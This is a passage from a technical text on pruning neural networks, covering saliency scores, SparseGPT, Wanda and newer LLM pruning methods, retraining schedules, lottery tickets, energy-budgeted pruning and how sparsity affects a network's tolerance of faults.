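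There is a complication, because in a fully trained network this slope averages to zero. Scaling a channel's output has the same effect as scaling all the weights that the next layer applies to it, and at a minimum no such change reduces the error. For a single image the slope usually isn't zero, though. Some images would benefit from a stronger channel and others from a weaker one. The score therefore takes the absolute value for each image before averaging:

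score = average over images of |∂E/∂z|.

A channel that strongly affects individual images gets a high score even if its effects cancel out on average.

Heyman tested this score for single weights, for whole channels and for the small filter grids that link one channel to another. The choice of what to remove mattered less for larger pieces. In ResNet-20, the score did slightly better than random removal while more than about 36% of the channels remained, and no better or even worse below that. Scoring channels by the average size of their weights worked very badly, because that average differed between layers, so some layers lost nearly all their channels. In a second network, which recognized digits, Heyman could remove about 29% of the units without a noticeable loss of accuracy, whether they were chosen by score or at random.

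The first-order score's small advantage seems to come from how many channels it left in each layer. When Heyman kept those numbers but used a different score to pick channels within each layer, the results were about the same. However, Heyman reset the surviving weights to their starting values before retraining, which discarded whatever the chosen channels had learned and made it hard for a better choice of channels to show a benefit. An engineer who can't fully retrain the network has more reason to choose carefully.

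*Small LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result for language models. Its pruned models were trained on 200 billion tokens, stripped of half their weights and then trained on another 50 billion. Models that were small from the start and trained on 250 billion tokens did as well as those pruned by whole units or layers. Only the models pruned by individual weights, or by weights in a fine pattern, did better than the small ones.

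### Mean replacement

Deleting a unit changes the next layer's sums even if the unit's output never varies. Suppose that the output averages 5, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that a unit in the next layer multiplies it by 2. Deleting it lowers that unit's sum by about 10. Mean replacement avoids most of this by adding the average contribution to the bias:

new bias = old bias + weight × average output.

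Here the bias rises by 10, and the remaining error is about 0.2, the weight times the standard deviation. If a unit's output is constant, removing it with this correction leaves no error. The correction takes no extra memory, because the bias already exists. Optimal Brain Surgeon would make the same correction if it could change only the bias.

With mean replacement, it makes sense to remove the units whose output varies least. *Train first VS prune first in neural networks*, a blog post, describes a test on a toy network that classifies points on a spiral. Removing the units with the smallest standard deviations left the map of the network's answers looking identical to the original, while removing a random half of the units in the middle layers often spoiled large areas of it. Standard deviation doesn't fully measure a unit's importance, since the next layer may give little or no weight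 to a unit that varies a lot or greatly amplify one that varies little.

Mean replacement makes pruning a unit even less like losing it to damage. If a fault silences the unit in this example, nothing corrects the bias and the full error of 10 remains. The units that can be pruned this way with the least error can be among the most harmful to lose to a fault.

### SparseGPT: Optimal Brain Surgeon one layer at a time

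Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, made Optimal Brain Surgeon practical for language models by pruning each layer separately. For each layer, they look for a mask M and new weights Ŵ that minimise

‖WX − (M ⊙ Ŵ)X‖²,

where X holds the layer's inputs for some sample text. This is the total squared change in the layer's outputs, the same kind of error as in the two-weight example. It is exactly quadratic, so the Optimal Brain Surgeon formulas are exact for each removal. The Hessian is XXᵀ, which has a row and a column for each input instead of each weight. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, that is 17 million entries, and all the layer's units share them.

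The units stop sharing once pruning begins, because each unit loses different weights and would then need its own inverse. SparseGPT gets around this by working through the weight matrix from left to right and adjusting only the weights further right. For 50% sparsity, it goes as follows:

1. Run 128 passages of web text through the model, record the layer's inputs and compute H⁻¹.
2. Take the first 128 columns of the weight matrix. Score each weight by w² / [H⁻¹]_qq and mark the lowest-scoring half.
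3. Go through these columns one at a time. Set the marked weights to zero and use the Optimal Brain Surgeon update to adjust the weights to their right.
4. Do the same for the next 128 columns, using the adjusted weights to compute the scores.
5. After the last column, move to the next layer.

The restriction makes the compensation less effective because few weights are left to adjust by the last columns, but it reduces computation by a factor of roughly the layer's width, which is in the thousands. Frantar and Alistarh processed the columns in their existing order, while *ROSE* (2026) reorders them to try to improve accuracy.

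SparseGPT pruned OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights, in about four hours on one graphics processor. At 50% sparsity without retraining, the model's perplexity fell from 8.35 to 8.21, though this small improvement depends on the test text and probably means little. Magnitude pruning to the same sparsity raised it to about 43,000. SparseGPT raised the perplexity of the smallest OPT model, which has 125 million weights, from 27.66 to 36.85. Frantar and Alistarh suggest that larger models are easier to prune because they have more excess weights.

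### Wanda: weight times input

Sun and colleagues found that most of SparseGPT's benefit at 50% sparsity was available without any matrix inverse. Their method, Wanda, runs the same sample text through the model and measures the overall size of each input, ‖xⱼ‖, which is the square root of the sum of its squares. It scores the weight from input j to unit i as

|wᵢⱼ| × ‖xⱼ‖.

Wanda then removes the lowest-scoring half of each unit's incoming weights, leaves the others unchanged, and runs the text through the pruned layer to get the inputs for the next one. In the two-weight example, using averages instead of sums, the scores are 2 and 2.83. Half their squares are 2 and 4, the same values that Optimal Brain Damage gives. Wanda in effect applies Optimal Brain Damage to each unit's output instead of the whole network's error.

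Pruning results depend heavily on which weights are compared with each other. In tests on LLaMA-7B at 50% sparsity, magnitude pruning gave a perplexity of 17.29 when it compared all the weights in a layer, but 8.86 when it compared only weights on the same input. Because the weights in each of these smaller groups share an input, the main flaw of magnitude pruning disappears. Wanda's score gave 7.95 when weights were compared across a whole layer and 7.26 when they were compared within each unit. Comparing weights within each unit brought no similar advantage in image classifiers.

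The next table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, that Sun and colleagues measured for two sizes of Llama-2 on seven sets of questions. They did not retrain the models. Random guessing would score about 36%.

| Method | 7B, 50% | 7B, 2:4 | 70B, 50% | 70B, 2:4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 59.7 | 59.7 | 67.1 | 67.1 |
| Magnitude | 51.1 | 45.6 | 60.9 | 60.0 |
| SparseGPT | 56.2 | 50.9 | 67.3 | 63.9 |
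| Wanda | 56.2 | 48.8 | 67.0 | 64.1 |

Computing Wanda's scores for LLaMA-7B took about half a second, compared with 203 seconds for SparseGPT's. Adjusting the surviving weights as well as pruning with Wanda made no difference at 50% sparsity, but at 70% it lowered LLaMA-7B's perplexity from 84.5 to 29.7, still far above the unpruned model's 5.68.

### Newer scores that don't need retraining

Many later methods add information to Wanda's score. *Wanda++* (2025) adds slopes computed within each block of a few layers, and *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) cites it as improving perplexity by up to 32% over Wanda. Mishra's F-WANDA runs one backward pass through the whole model to find which units most affect its predictions. At 50% sparsity, this raised Llama-2-7B's score on the knowledge test by 1.6 percentage points over Wanda, in a single run. It took 2.4 times as long as Wanda but less than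 half as long as SparseGPT. *Efficient Post-Training Pruning of Large Language Models with Statistical Correction* (2026) reports that a simple correction after pruning, based on summary statistics, lowers perplexity at 50% sparsity.

Wanda treats the weight matrices that produce a language model's queries and keys as independent. The model multiplies these two sets of numbers to decide which earlier words are relevant, so the importance of a query weight depends on the keys, and vice versa. *QK-Wanda* (Ilin and Richtárik, 2026) takes this into account, which reduced the error in the products by an average of 60% at 50% sparsity. The models' predictions didn't improve consistently, though. The clearest gain was for Llama-2-70B with 80% of its query and key weights removed, where average accuracy was 5.9 points higher than with Wanda.

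*The Unseen Frontier* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is why layer-by-layer methods stall at 50% to 60% sparsity. Small errors in each layer accumulate through later layers. Each pruned layer also has to match the original layer, although the best sparse model might work differently inside.

### The strongest methods of 2025 and 2026

Lee and colleagues' method, ELSA, minimises the whole model's error in predicting text. It keeps two copies of the weights, one dense and one sparse. The dense copy is trained on text, with a penalty for differing from the sparse one. At intervals, ELSA rebuilds the sparse copy by copying the dense one and zeroing the weights with the lowest values of F × w², where w is the weight and F is the average squared slope of the error with respect to that weight. ELSA also keeps a running total of the remaining differences between the copies and uses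 it to push them together until they agree. Because F is an estimate of the curvature, the score is the Optimal Brain Damage saliency apart from a factor of ½, here applied to a model with billions of weights.

ETAPS is the strongest of the methods compared in *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). It scores each weight by its absolute value times the average absolute slope, and ranks all the weights in the model together. It removes weights in up to 32 steps, and between steps it trains a small share of those that remain, equal to about 1% of the model's original weights. The table shows the paper's results for Llama-2-7B, which has a perplexity of 5.47 and an average accuracy of 60.2% before pruning. ALPS (2024) prunes one layer at a time, optimising the mask and the surviving weights together.

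| Method | Training during pruning | Perplexity at 50% | at 70% | at 90% | Accuracy at 70% | at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | no | 16.0 | 50,000 | 48,000 | 33.6% | 32.8% |
| Wanda | no | 6.92 | 77.1 | 6,477 | 35.3% | 32.6% |
| SparseGPT | no | 7.00 | 27.8 | 1,369 | 41.7% | 32.2% |
| ALPS | no | 6.85 | 18.9 | 232 | 45.4% | 32.2% |
| ELSA | yes | 7.27 | 12.4 | 28.0 | 46.7% | 38.4% |
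| ETAPS | yes | 6.66 | 11.0 | 21.0 | 49.2% | 38.8% |

Lee and colleagues describe ELSA as keeping "high model fidelity" at up to 90% sparsity. The perplexities are far better than those of earlier methods, but an accuracy of 38% or 39% is only slightly better than guessing. Even at 70% sparsity, the best method loses 11 points. Llama-2-13B holds up better: ETAPS scores 56.3% at 70% sparsity and 41.9% at 90%, compared with 63.4% before pruning. With the 2:4 pattern, ETAPS scored 53.7% on the 7-billion-weight model, about the same as the 54.0% of MaskLLM (2024), which uses training to learn which weights to keep in each group of four.

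Ranking all the weights together leaves some parts of a model much sparser than others. At 90% sparsity overall, one matrix in Llama-2-7B kept 42% of its weights and another kept 0.1%. The overall sparsity therefore doesn't show how many more connections any one layer can spare.

Randrianantenaina and colleagues also changed one part of ETAPS at a time, which helps to separate the effect of choosing the right weights from the effect of training the survivors. These are the perplexities for Llama-2-7B, each from a single run:

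| Version of ETAPS | 50% sparsity | 90% sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 6.66 | 21.0 |
| Magnitude as the score | 6.71 | 32.6 |
| Absolute value taken after averaging the slopes | 9.31 | 33.2 |
| No training of survivors | 8.31 | 463 |

At 50% sparsity, magnitude worked almost as well as the better score, as long as the remaining weights could adjust through training. The difference was larger in two smaller models, where using magnitude raised perplexity from 10.1 to 11.2 and from 14.8 to 17.6. At 90%, the score clearly mattered for all three models, but leaving out the training did much more harm than using the wrong score. The third row shows the problem with first-order scores described earlier, since slopes that cancel out on average reveal little about which weights the model needs.

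## How networks are pruned in practice: retraining, schedules and energy budgets

The score determines which weights to remove first, but an engineer also has to decide how many to remove at once, how to train the rest, and when to stop. If the aim is to save energy, the energy each weight uses also matters, and this can differ greatly between layers.

### The train, prune and retrain loop

Most pruning of image classifiers follows the same loop:

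1. Train the dense network.
2. Score the weights, set the lowest-scoring ones to zero and record their positions in the mask.
3. Retrain the surviving weights while holding the removed ones at zero.
4. Measure accuracy on validation images, which are kept apart from both the training images and the final test. If accuracy is still acceptable, return to step 2. Otherwise, go back to the previous version and stop.

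Han and colleagues used this loop in 2015 to shrink AlexNet by a factor of about 9 and VGG-16 by a factor of about 13. They gave each layer its own threshold, a multiple of the standard deviation of its weights, and chose lower multiples for layers where pruning quickly reduced accuracy. AlexNet's first convolutional layer was the most sensitive and kept 84% of its weights.

These totals largely reflect the networks' fully connected layers, in which every unit has a separate weight for every input. Such layers hold 96% of AlexNet's weights, and pruning shrank them about tenfold, compared with less than threefold for the convolutional layers.

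### One large cut or many small ones

When Han and colleagues pruned AlexNet in a single step, they could shrink it by a factor of 5 (80% sparsity) before it lost accuracy. Alternating pruning and retraining raised the limit to a factor of 9 (89% sparsity).

Janusz, Wojnar and colleagues (2025), in *One Shot vs. Iterative*, compared three schedules. One makes a single cut. A constant schedule removes the same number of weights in every round, and a geometric schedule removes the same fraction r of the surviving weights, so that after n rounds the fraction left is

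(1 − r)ⁿ.

A geometric schedule that removes r = 20% of the remaining weights each round leaves 10.7% of the original weights after ten rounds. A constant schedule reaches 90% sparsity in ten rounds by removing 9% of the original weights each time. This is a small share of the remaining weights at first, but 47% of them (9 of every 19) in the last round. The geometric schedule usually gave better results.

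In image classifiers, a single cut worked best below about 80% sparsity and repeated cuts worked best above it, even when each schedule had the same total retraining. The crossover fits Han and colleagues' result for AlexNet. Repeated cuts had a larger advantage in a language model with 33 million weights, which became worse after a single cut of only 10% to 20%. Janusz and colleagues also tried a mixed schedule that makes 60% to 80% of the planned reduction in one cut, retrains for a long time, and then continues in small steps. This schedule was best at nearly every sparsity they tested.

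Each retraining phase ended when validation accuracy had not improved for a set number of passes through the data. Many earlier studies fixed the length of retraining, sometimes at a single pass per round, which put repeated pruning at a disadvantage.

The shape of the error around the trained network helps to explain why a large cut can fail. Paul, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, treat the error as a bowl with the trained network at the bottom. Suppose that a rise in error of up to ε is acceptable. In a direction with curvature λᵢ, the weights can move a distance

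rᵢ = √(2ε / λᵢ)

before the error rises that much. If a cut moves the network a distance R, retraining can find an acceptable solution only if the fraction of weights removed is below about

average over all directions of rᵢ² / (R² + rᵢ²).

Flat directions contribute almost 1 to this average and steep ones almost 0. If half the directions have rᵢ = 3R and the other half rᵢ = R/3, they contribute 0.9 and 0.1, so the limit is 50%. A bigger cut has to remove larger weights, which increases R and lowers the limit. The bowl also becomes steeper as the network gets sparser, so later cuts must be smaller.

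The formula assumes that the removed weights are a random selection, and it predicted the limits of random pruning well. Magnitude pruning sometimes went slightly beyond those limits, because small weights tend to lie in flatter directions of the loss landscape. Paul and colleagues adjusted the size of each cut to the network's condition and needed 7 rounds to reach a sparsity that took 11 rounds with cuts fixed at 20%.

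### What retraining does to the surviving weights

Retraining adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the removed ones. In the earlier two-weight example, a unit computes 2x₁ + x₂ from inputs that tend to rise and fall together. After pruning removes the first weight, retraining raises the second from 1 to 1.5. The table shows what happens if a fault then destroys the second weight.

| State of the unit | Error before the fault | Error after losing the second weight |
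|---|---|---|
| Both weights present | 0 | 4 |
| First weight pruned, no retraining | 2 | 10 |
| First weight pruned, second retrained | 1 | 10 |

Retraining halves the error that pruning caused, but it doesn't restore the removed weight. Losing the second weight now adds 9 to the error, compared with 4 in the dense unit. Most of this difference comes from removing the first weight, since losing the second would add 8 even without retraining. In a large network, many other weights may contribute to the same output, so the effect could be much weaker. Still, a pruned network can be easier to damage than a dense one even when it is equally accurate.

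Retraining also makes further pruning possible. Just after a round of magnitude pruning, the smallest weights are gone, so another cut would have to remove larger ones. Paul and colleagues found that retraining produces new small weights if it uses large enough steps. Training normally starts with large steps and ends with small ones. Repeating this whole schedule after each cut worked, while continuing with only the small steps left fewer small weights and failed at lower sparsities. With suitable retraining, ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-20 made mostly of convolutional layers, could lose about 90% of its weights and remain as accurate on ImageNet.

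The best way to train a network before pruning depends on whether it will be retrained afterwards. Han and colleagues compared two penalties that discourage large weights during training. Penalizing the absolute values of the weights pushed more of them close to zero and gave better accuracy immediately after pruning, but penalizing their squares gave better accuracy after retraining.

### Lottery tickets

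Pruned networks usually learn poorly when trained from scratch, which makes it hard to save energy by training only the weights a network needs, even if that is just a tenth of them. Han and colleagues advised keeping the surviving weights' trained values, because retraining from new random values gave worse results.

Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proposed that the original random values matter. Their hypothesis is that a dense network with random starting weights w₀ contains a much smaller network, M ⊙ w₀, that can be trained by itself to at least the same accuracy in no more training steps. They call this smaller network a winning ticket, because its weights happened to start with values that suit training. They looked for winning tickets as follows:

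1. Give a dense network random weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Remove the smallest 20% or so of the surviving weights.
4. Reset the rest to their saved starting values.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the network is small enough, then train it a final time.

In a digit-recognition network with 266,000 weights, tickets that kept 21% of the weights learned fastest, reaching their lowest validation error in 38% fewer steps than the dense network. A ticket with only 3.6% of the weights still did as well as the dense network. When Frankle and Carbin gave the same connections new random values, accuracy had already fallen below the dense network's with 21% of the weights left. In three small convolutional networks, tickets stayed more accurate than the original networks until only about 2% of the weights remained.

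Finding a ticket this way takes more computation than ordinary training. Pruning to 3.6% of the weights takes about 15 rounds, each with a full training run. The result is evidence about what small networks can learn, but the method doesn't save energy on training.

The original procedure also failed on larger networks. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) reports that a pruned ResNet-50 reset to its starting values reached 73.7% accuracy on ImageNet, 2.4 points below the dense network. Networks with randomly chosen connections reached 73.1%, so the procedure's choice of connections gave almost no advantage.

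Resetting the weights to their values from slightly later in training, which is called rewinding, solved the problem. For ResNet-50, going back to the fifth pass through the training data, 5.5% of the way through training, was enough. Frankle and colleagues explain this with a stability test. They train two copies of a network on the same examples in different orders, then mix the copies' final weights in various proportions. The network passes if the mixtures make about as few errors as the copies, which means both copies ended up in the same low-error region. Very sparse networks reached full accuracy only when trained from a point at which they passed this test. Small digit-recognition networks passed it from the start, while larger networks needed some training first.

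This weakens the original hypothesis, because the weights are no longer random by that point. *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning* (Maene, Li and Moens, 2021) showed that a more stable training method allows the weights of large networks to be reset all the way to their starting values. But it also concluded that tickets mostly retrain to regions the dense network had already found. On this view, nobody could have found the tickets without training the dense network first.

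The exact choice of connections may also matter less than it seemed. In *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2026), two convolutional networks performed about as well as the original tickets after their surviving connections were shuffled within each layer. This suggests that the number of weights left in each layer explains much of the tickets' success. Heyman reached a similar conclusion about pruning channels. In a small vision transformer, which uses the same basic design as language models, the original tickets were clearly better than the shuffled versions.

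Frankle and colleagues also measured how many weights can be randomly pruned from a network before training no longer brings it to full accuracy. ResNet-20 still reached full accuracy after losing 20% of its weights, and a version of VGG-16 did so after losing about 83%. These results are weak evidence of how well a finished network withstands damage, because it gets no further training to make up for the loss.

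### Networks that are sparse throughout training

Dynamic sparse training keeps the network sparse throughout training. It starts with a random selection of connections and regularly replaces the least useful ones, without changing the total number. Sparse Evolutionary Training (SET) introduced the method in 2018. Each SET update removes the active weights with the smallest absolute values and adds an equal number of new connections at random (*When Data Is Scarce*, 2026). The new weights start at zero, so adding them doesn't immediately change the output.

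Evci, Gale and colleagues (2019), in *Rigging the Lottery*, replaced the random choice with one based on slopes. Their method, RigL, calculates how quickly the error would change if each missing weight moved away from zero, and adds the connections with the steepest slopes. This calculation covers all possible connections, but RigL does it only once every 100 training steps. The share of connections it replaces at step t is

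(α / 2) × (1 + cos(πt / T)),

where α is the initial share and T is the step at which replacements end. Evci and colleagues set α to 30%, so the share fell to 15% halfway to T and to zero at T, about three-quarters of the way through training.

The next table shows their results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where the dense network scored 76.8%. The last two columns compare the arithmetic needed for training with the dense network's. The figures for gradual pruning, which removes weights during a single training run, come from an earlier study.

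| Method | Accuracy at 80% sparsity | at 90% | Training arithmetic at 80% | at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed random connections | 70.6% | 65.8% | 23% | 10% |
| Small dense network of similar size | 72.1% | 68.9% | 20% | 12% |
| SET | 72.9% | 69.6% | 23% | 10% |
| RigL | 74.6% | 72.0% | 23% | 10% |
| Gradual magnitude pruning | 75.6% | 73.9% | 56% | 51% |
| RigL, trained five times as long | 76.6% | 75.7% | 114% | 52% |

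At 90% sparsity, the longer RigL run was 1.8 points more accurate than gradual pruning for about the same amount of arithmetic. Both needed about half as much arithmetic as dense training, but only on a computer that skips every zero.

Dynamic sparse training is still uncommon in language models, according to *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity* (2026). One difficulty is that training programs usually scale the changes to each weight using a record of its past slopes. Randrianantenaina and colleagues explain that a new connection has no record, so its first changes are often far too large. They cite a 2026 study in which introducing new weights gradually made training more stable in models with 60 million to 1 billion weights. Sulyok and colleagues' damage tests, described later, used networks trained with changing connections.

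### Pruning to an energy budget

The methods so far limit the number of weights. A battery limits energy instead, which leads to a different problem:

minimise the error L(w), subject to E(w) ≤ B,

where E(w) is the energy that a network with weights w uses for each input, and B is the budget. E(w) is usually an estimate that adds up the arithmetic and the memory reads and writes, with each multiplied by its energy cost.

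The layer with the most weights need not use the most energy. Take two layers of LeNet-5, a small convolutional digit reader that Han and colleagues pruned. The convolutional layer has 25,000 weights and applies each one at 64 positions, which takes 1.6 million multiplications. The fully connected layer has 400,000 weights and uses each once. Using the 45-nanometre costs given earlier, suppose that each multiplication also needs an addition and two reads from on-chip memory, for a total of 14.6 picojoules. Fetching a weight from off-chip memory costs another 640 picojoules, shared among all the images in a batch. The energy per image, in microjoules, is then:

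| | Convolutional layer | Fully connected layer |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 25,000 | 400,000 |
| Multiplications | 1,600,000 | 400,000 |
| Energy, weights already on the chip | 23 | 6 |
| Energy, weights fetched for a batch of 44 images | 24 | 12 |
| Energy, weights fetched for every image | 39 | 262 |

If the weights stay on the chip, the convolutional layer has one-sixteenth as many weights as the fully connected layer but uses four times as much energy, so removing one of its weights saves 64 times as much energy. If the chip has to fetch every weight for each image, the fully connected layer uses far more energy than the convolutional layer.

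In *Designing Energy-Efficient Convolutional Neural Networks using Energy-Aware Pruning*, Yang, Chen and Sze (2016) used this kind of estimate to decide where to prune. They calculated that AlexNet's convolutional layers hold 3.8% of the weights but use 72.6% of the energy, assuming batches of 44 images. A phone that fetches the weights for one image at a time would probably use a larger share of its energy on the fully connected layers.

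Their method starts with the layers that use the most energy, because layers pruned early can lose more weights before accuracy suffers. In each layer, it removes slightly too many small weights, restores the ones that most reduce the error in the layer's output, and adjusts the remaining weights to reduce that error further. After pruning every layer, it retrains the whole network, estimates the energy use again, and repeats the process until accuracy has fallen by a set amount, such as 1%.

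Energy-aware pruning cut AlexNet's estimated energy by a factor of 3.7, to 27% of the original. An earlier version pruned by magnitude used 47%, even though it had only slightly more weights. In the first convolutional layer, magnitude pruning had removed 16% of the weights, while the energy-aware method removed 83%. The energy-aware version lost 0.9 points of accuracy and the magnitude-pruned version lost 0.1, so the comparison isn't quite fair. GoogLeNet, a more compact classifier, lost two-thirds of its weights, but its energy fell only by a factor of 1.6. Much of the energy went into moving the numbers passed between layers, and the chip has to fetch an input if even one surviving weight uses it.

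Yang, Chen and Sze's method lowers energy as far as accuracy allows but can't aim for a particular budget. Yang, Zhu and Liu (2018), in *Energy-Constrained Compression for Deep Neural Networks*, enforce the budget during training. After each ordinary training step, they look for the closest set of weights that meets the limit. This is a knapsack problem, the task of packing the most valuable items into a bag that can carry only so much. Each weight's value is its square, and its cost is the energy it uses. The program sorts the weights by

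w² / energy used by w

and keeps those with the highest ratios until it reaches the budget. In the LeNet-5 example with weights on the chip, a convolutional weight costs 64 times as much as a fully connected one, so it has to be 8 times as large to be equally worth keeping. The program lowers the budget gradually and also trains the sparse network to imitate the dense one's outputs.

These are their results for AlexNet on ImageNet. An answer counts as correct if the right label is among the network's five best guesses.

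| Method | Estimated energy | Weights kept | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude pruning | 34% | 8% | 0.7 |
| Energy-aware pruning | 27% | 9% | 0.8 |
| Enforced budget of 26% | 26% | 31% | 0.5 |

The network that used the least energy kept more than three times as many weights as the others. An energy budget therefore doesn't determine a network's sparsity, and networks that use the same energy could have very different amounts of redundancy. The energy saving is an estimate for a specialised chip that skips zeros, stores only the surviving weights and uses negligible energy to unpack them.

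### Measured time and energy

An energy estimate made for one device can be wrong for another. According to the survey *Energy-Aware Deep Learning on Resource-Constrained Hardware* (2025), reducing memory doesn't guarantee the lowest energy use, and the most efficient network on one device may not be the most efficient on another. Measurements in *Pruning and Quantization Impact on Graph Neural Networks* (2025) show that energy use doesn't fall linearly as sparsity rises.

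Recent methods therefore use timings from the actual hardware. Barker, Paraskeva and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Structured Pruning Under Resource Constraints for Hardware-Efficient Large Language Models*, prune language models for a small Nvidia board, the Jetson Orin Nano Super. They first time several versions of each part of the model: dense, unstructured, 2:4, pruned in rectangular blocks, and with whole channels removed. A program then chooses one version of each part to minimise

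sum of the estimated harm, subject to fixed cost + sum of the measured times ≤ B.

This is again a knapsack problem, but the choice is among prepared options instead of single weights. The limit can also be on memory. In a common storage format with 32-bit position records, a half-empty matrix took 1.5 times as much memory as the dense one, while the 2:4 version took 0.56 times as much. The programs for the finest-grained patterns were slower than dense multiplication even with most weights removed. Counting only the surviving weights would not rule out these options.

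Barker and colleagues also had to set a minimum density for each part. Without it, the program removed nearly everything from a few parts, which looked harmless by the score but ruined the model. With the minimum in place, the method gave better models for the same time or memory than earlier methods without retraining.

On a microcontroller, pruning can speed up a network by more than it cuts the arithmetic if it also cuts traffic to slow memory. *PruneNAS* (2026) reports that networks pruned to a third and a sixth of their original arithmetic ran 3.64 and 6.42 times as fast. Networks pruned to the same arithmetic by DepGraph, a method that treats layers more uniformly, ran 2.40 and 3.83 times as fast. The faster networks needed less working memory, so they relied less on slow memory chips outside the processor.

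These methods optimise time or memory, and any energy saving follows from that. In *Optimization of DNN-based HSI Segmentation FPGA-based SoC for ADS* (2025), a study of image analysis for vehicles on a reprogrammable chip, pruning made a network 2.86 times as fast, while power use barely differed between pruned versions. If power stays the same, energy per image falls to about 35% of its original level. *OnDA* (2026) reports direct measurements from a current sensor on a Jetson board, where pruning a network that recognises spoken keywords used extra energy at first. The smaller network then needed less energy for the training that adapted it to its user, and this saving soon exceeded the energy used for pruning.

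### Choosing where to stop

Plotting accuracy against the number of surviving weights usually gives a curve that is flat at first and then drops. For AlexNet with repeated retraining, the curve stayed flat up to a ninefold reduction and fell sharply after a tenfold one. A common rule is to choose the highest sparsity s for which

accuracy of the dense network − accuracy at sparsity s ≤ τ,

where τ is the largest acceptable loss. In *Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks* (2025), τ is 1%. Paul and colleagues use a stricter limit, the standard deviation between dense networks trained separately, so that the loss is no larger than the usual variation between runs. If a battery or a deadline sets the limit instead, the engineer chooses the most accurate network that meets it.

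The last pruning steps before accuracy drops save little memory. Pruning AlexNet to a fifth of its size removes 48.8 million weights, and continuing to a ninth removes only 5.5 million more. Stopping early therefore gives up little of the memory saving and may leave some redundancy.

Every point on the curve is measured after retraining, so the curve doesn't show how much redundancy is left. An engineer who expects faults therefore needs to damage each candidate network and measure its accuracy again, without retraining it, before choosing one.

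## Why sparsity could weaken a network or protect it

Pruning can reduce the number of faults but increase the harm each one does. A calculation for a single unit shows when each effect is larger, which depends mainly on whether damage deletes weights or changes them.

### Deleting connections

Suppose that a unit adds up n equal contributions of S/n, for a total of S, and that damage deletes each connection independently with probability p. The average output falls to

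(1 − p)S,

whatever the value of n. Each contribution has a variance of p(1 − p)(S/n)². Variances of independent quantities add up, so the output has a variance of p(1 − p)S²/n. Its standard deviation, divided by the average output, is

√(p / ((1 − p)n)).

If p is 10%, this relative spread is about 1% for a unit with 1,000 connections and 3.3% for one with 100. Both units lose a tenth of their output on average, but the loss varies more for the sparser one.

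The extra uncertainty is harmful if the average outcome is acceptable, but it can help if the average is too low. If the unit needs 85% of its normal output, the one with 100 connections falls short about 4% of the time, and the one with 1,000 falls short less than once in a million. If it needs 95%, both usually fall short, but the sparser unit reaches that level about 6% of the time and the denser one almost never does.

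A drop in the average is sometimes harmless. If a network has no biases and its units replace negative sums with zero, shrinking every sum by 10% shrinks all the final outputs by the same factor, so the highest-scoring label stays the same. Sparsity makes the losses more uneven, which can change the label.

### Adding errors to the survivors

Now suppose that every connection survives, but damage adds an independent random error to each weight, with an average of zero and a variance of σ². If all the inputs are 1, the output error is the sum of n such errors and has a variance of

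nσ².

Here the sparser unit does better. The table compares two units with the same normal output of 100, using σ = 0.1.

| | 1,000 weights of 0.1 | 100 weights of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average output after 10% deletion | 90 | 90 |
| Standard deviation after 10% deletion | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Average output with added errors | 100 | 100 |
| Standard deviation with added errors | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Deletion and added error can therefore favour opposite designs. Deleting a small weight does little harm, so it helps to divide the work among many weights. An added error is just as large on a small weight as on a large one, so more weights only let in more error. If both kinds of damage occur, the variance is

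p(1 − p)S²/n + (1 − p)nσ²,

which is lowest when n = S√p / σ. With the numbers above, that is 316 connections and a standard deviation of 2.4, compared with 3.1 for either 100 or 1,000 connections.

The advantage of sparsity depends on how the errors arise. If their size is proportional to the weights, σ is ten times larger in the sparser unit, and the denser unit again withstands them better. This can happen with integer weights, because the largest weight usually sets the size of each integer step. If a fixed number of errors strikes each unit, the variance is the same for both. If the errors have a nonzero average μ, they also shift the output by nμ, whose square grows as n². *From Arithmetic to Logic* (Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues, 2026) derives both the n and the n² terms for bit flips.

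Trained networks show a hint of the same conflict. Sulyok and colleagues compared two ways of training sparse networks. One made the networks better at withstanding random loss of links on three of four datasets, but slightly worse at withstanding random noise in the weights.

### When the total signal changes

The table assumes the 100 remaining weights have grown tenfold to make up for the missing ones. Without that growth, the sparser unit's output would be 10. Added errors would still have a standard deviation of 1, or 10% of the signal, compared with 3.2% in the dense unit. Pruning protects the unit from added errors only if retraining or rescaling restores the signal.

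Real units need less rescaling than this, because their positive and negative contributions partly cancel. If the signs are random, the typical total grows with √n instead of n. *On the Stability of the Jacobian Matrix in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) analyses networks that lose a random fraction s of their weights before training, and finds that multiplying the remaining weights by 1/√(1 − s) keeps signals stable from layer to layer. At 90% sparsity, the factor is 3.2.

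A dense unit also loses its advantage under deletion when its connections' contributions have random signs and partly cancel. Deleting a fraction p of the connections then typically changes the total by √p times its usual size. For 10% deletion, this is about 32%, whether the unit has 100 connections or 1,000.

### Unequal contributions

If the contributions are c₁, c₂ and so on, the variance after random deletion is p(1 − p)Σcᵢ². The unit then has the same relative spread as one with

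S² / Σcᵢ²

equal connections, which can be called its effective number of connections. Suppose that one connection supplies half of the total and 999 others share the rest. The effective number is only 4, and the relative spread at 10% deletion is 17%. A unit with 100 equal connections would be much more predictable.

*The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) describes the two extremes for units that crash, meaning that their outputs drop to zero. When n units contribute equally to an output of 1 and each crashes with a small probability p, the variance of the output is about p/n. When one unit produces the whole output, the variance is about p, however many idle units the network has.

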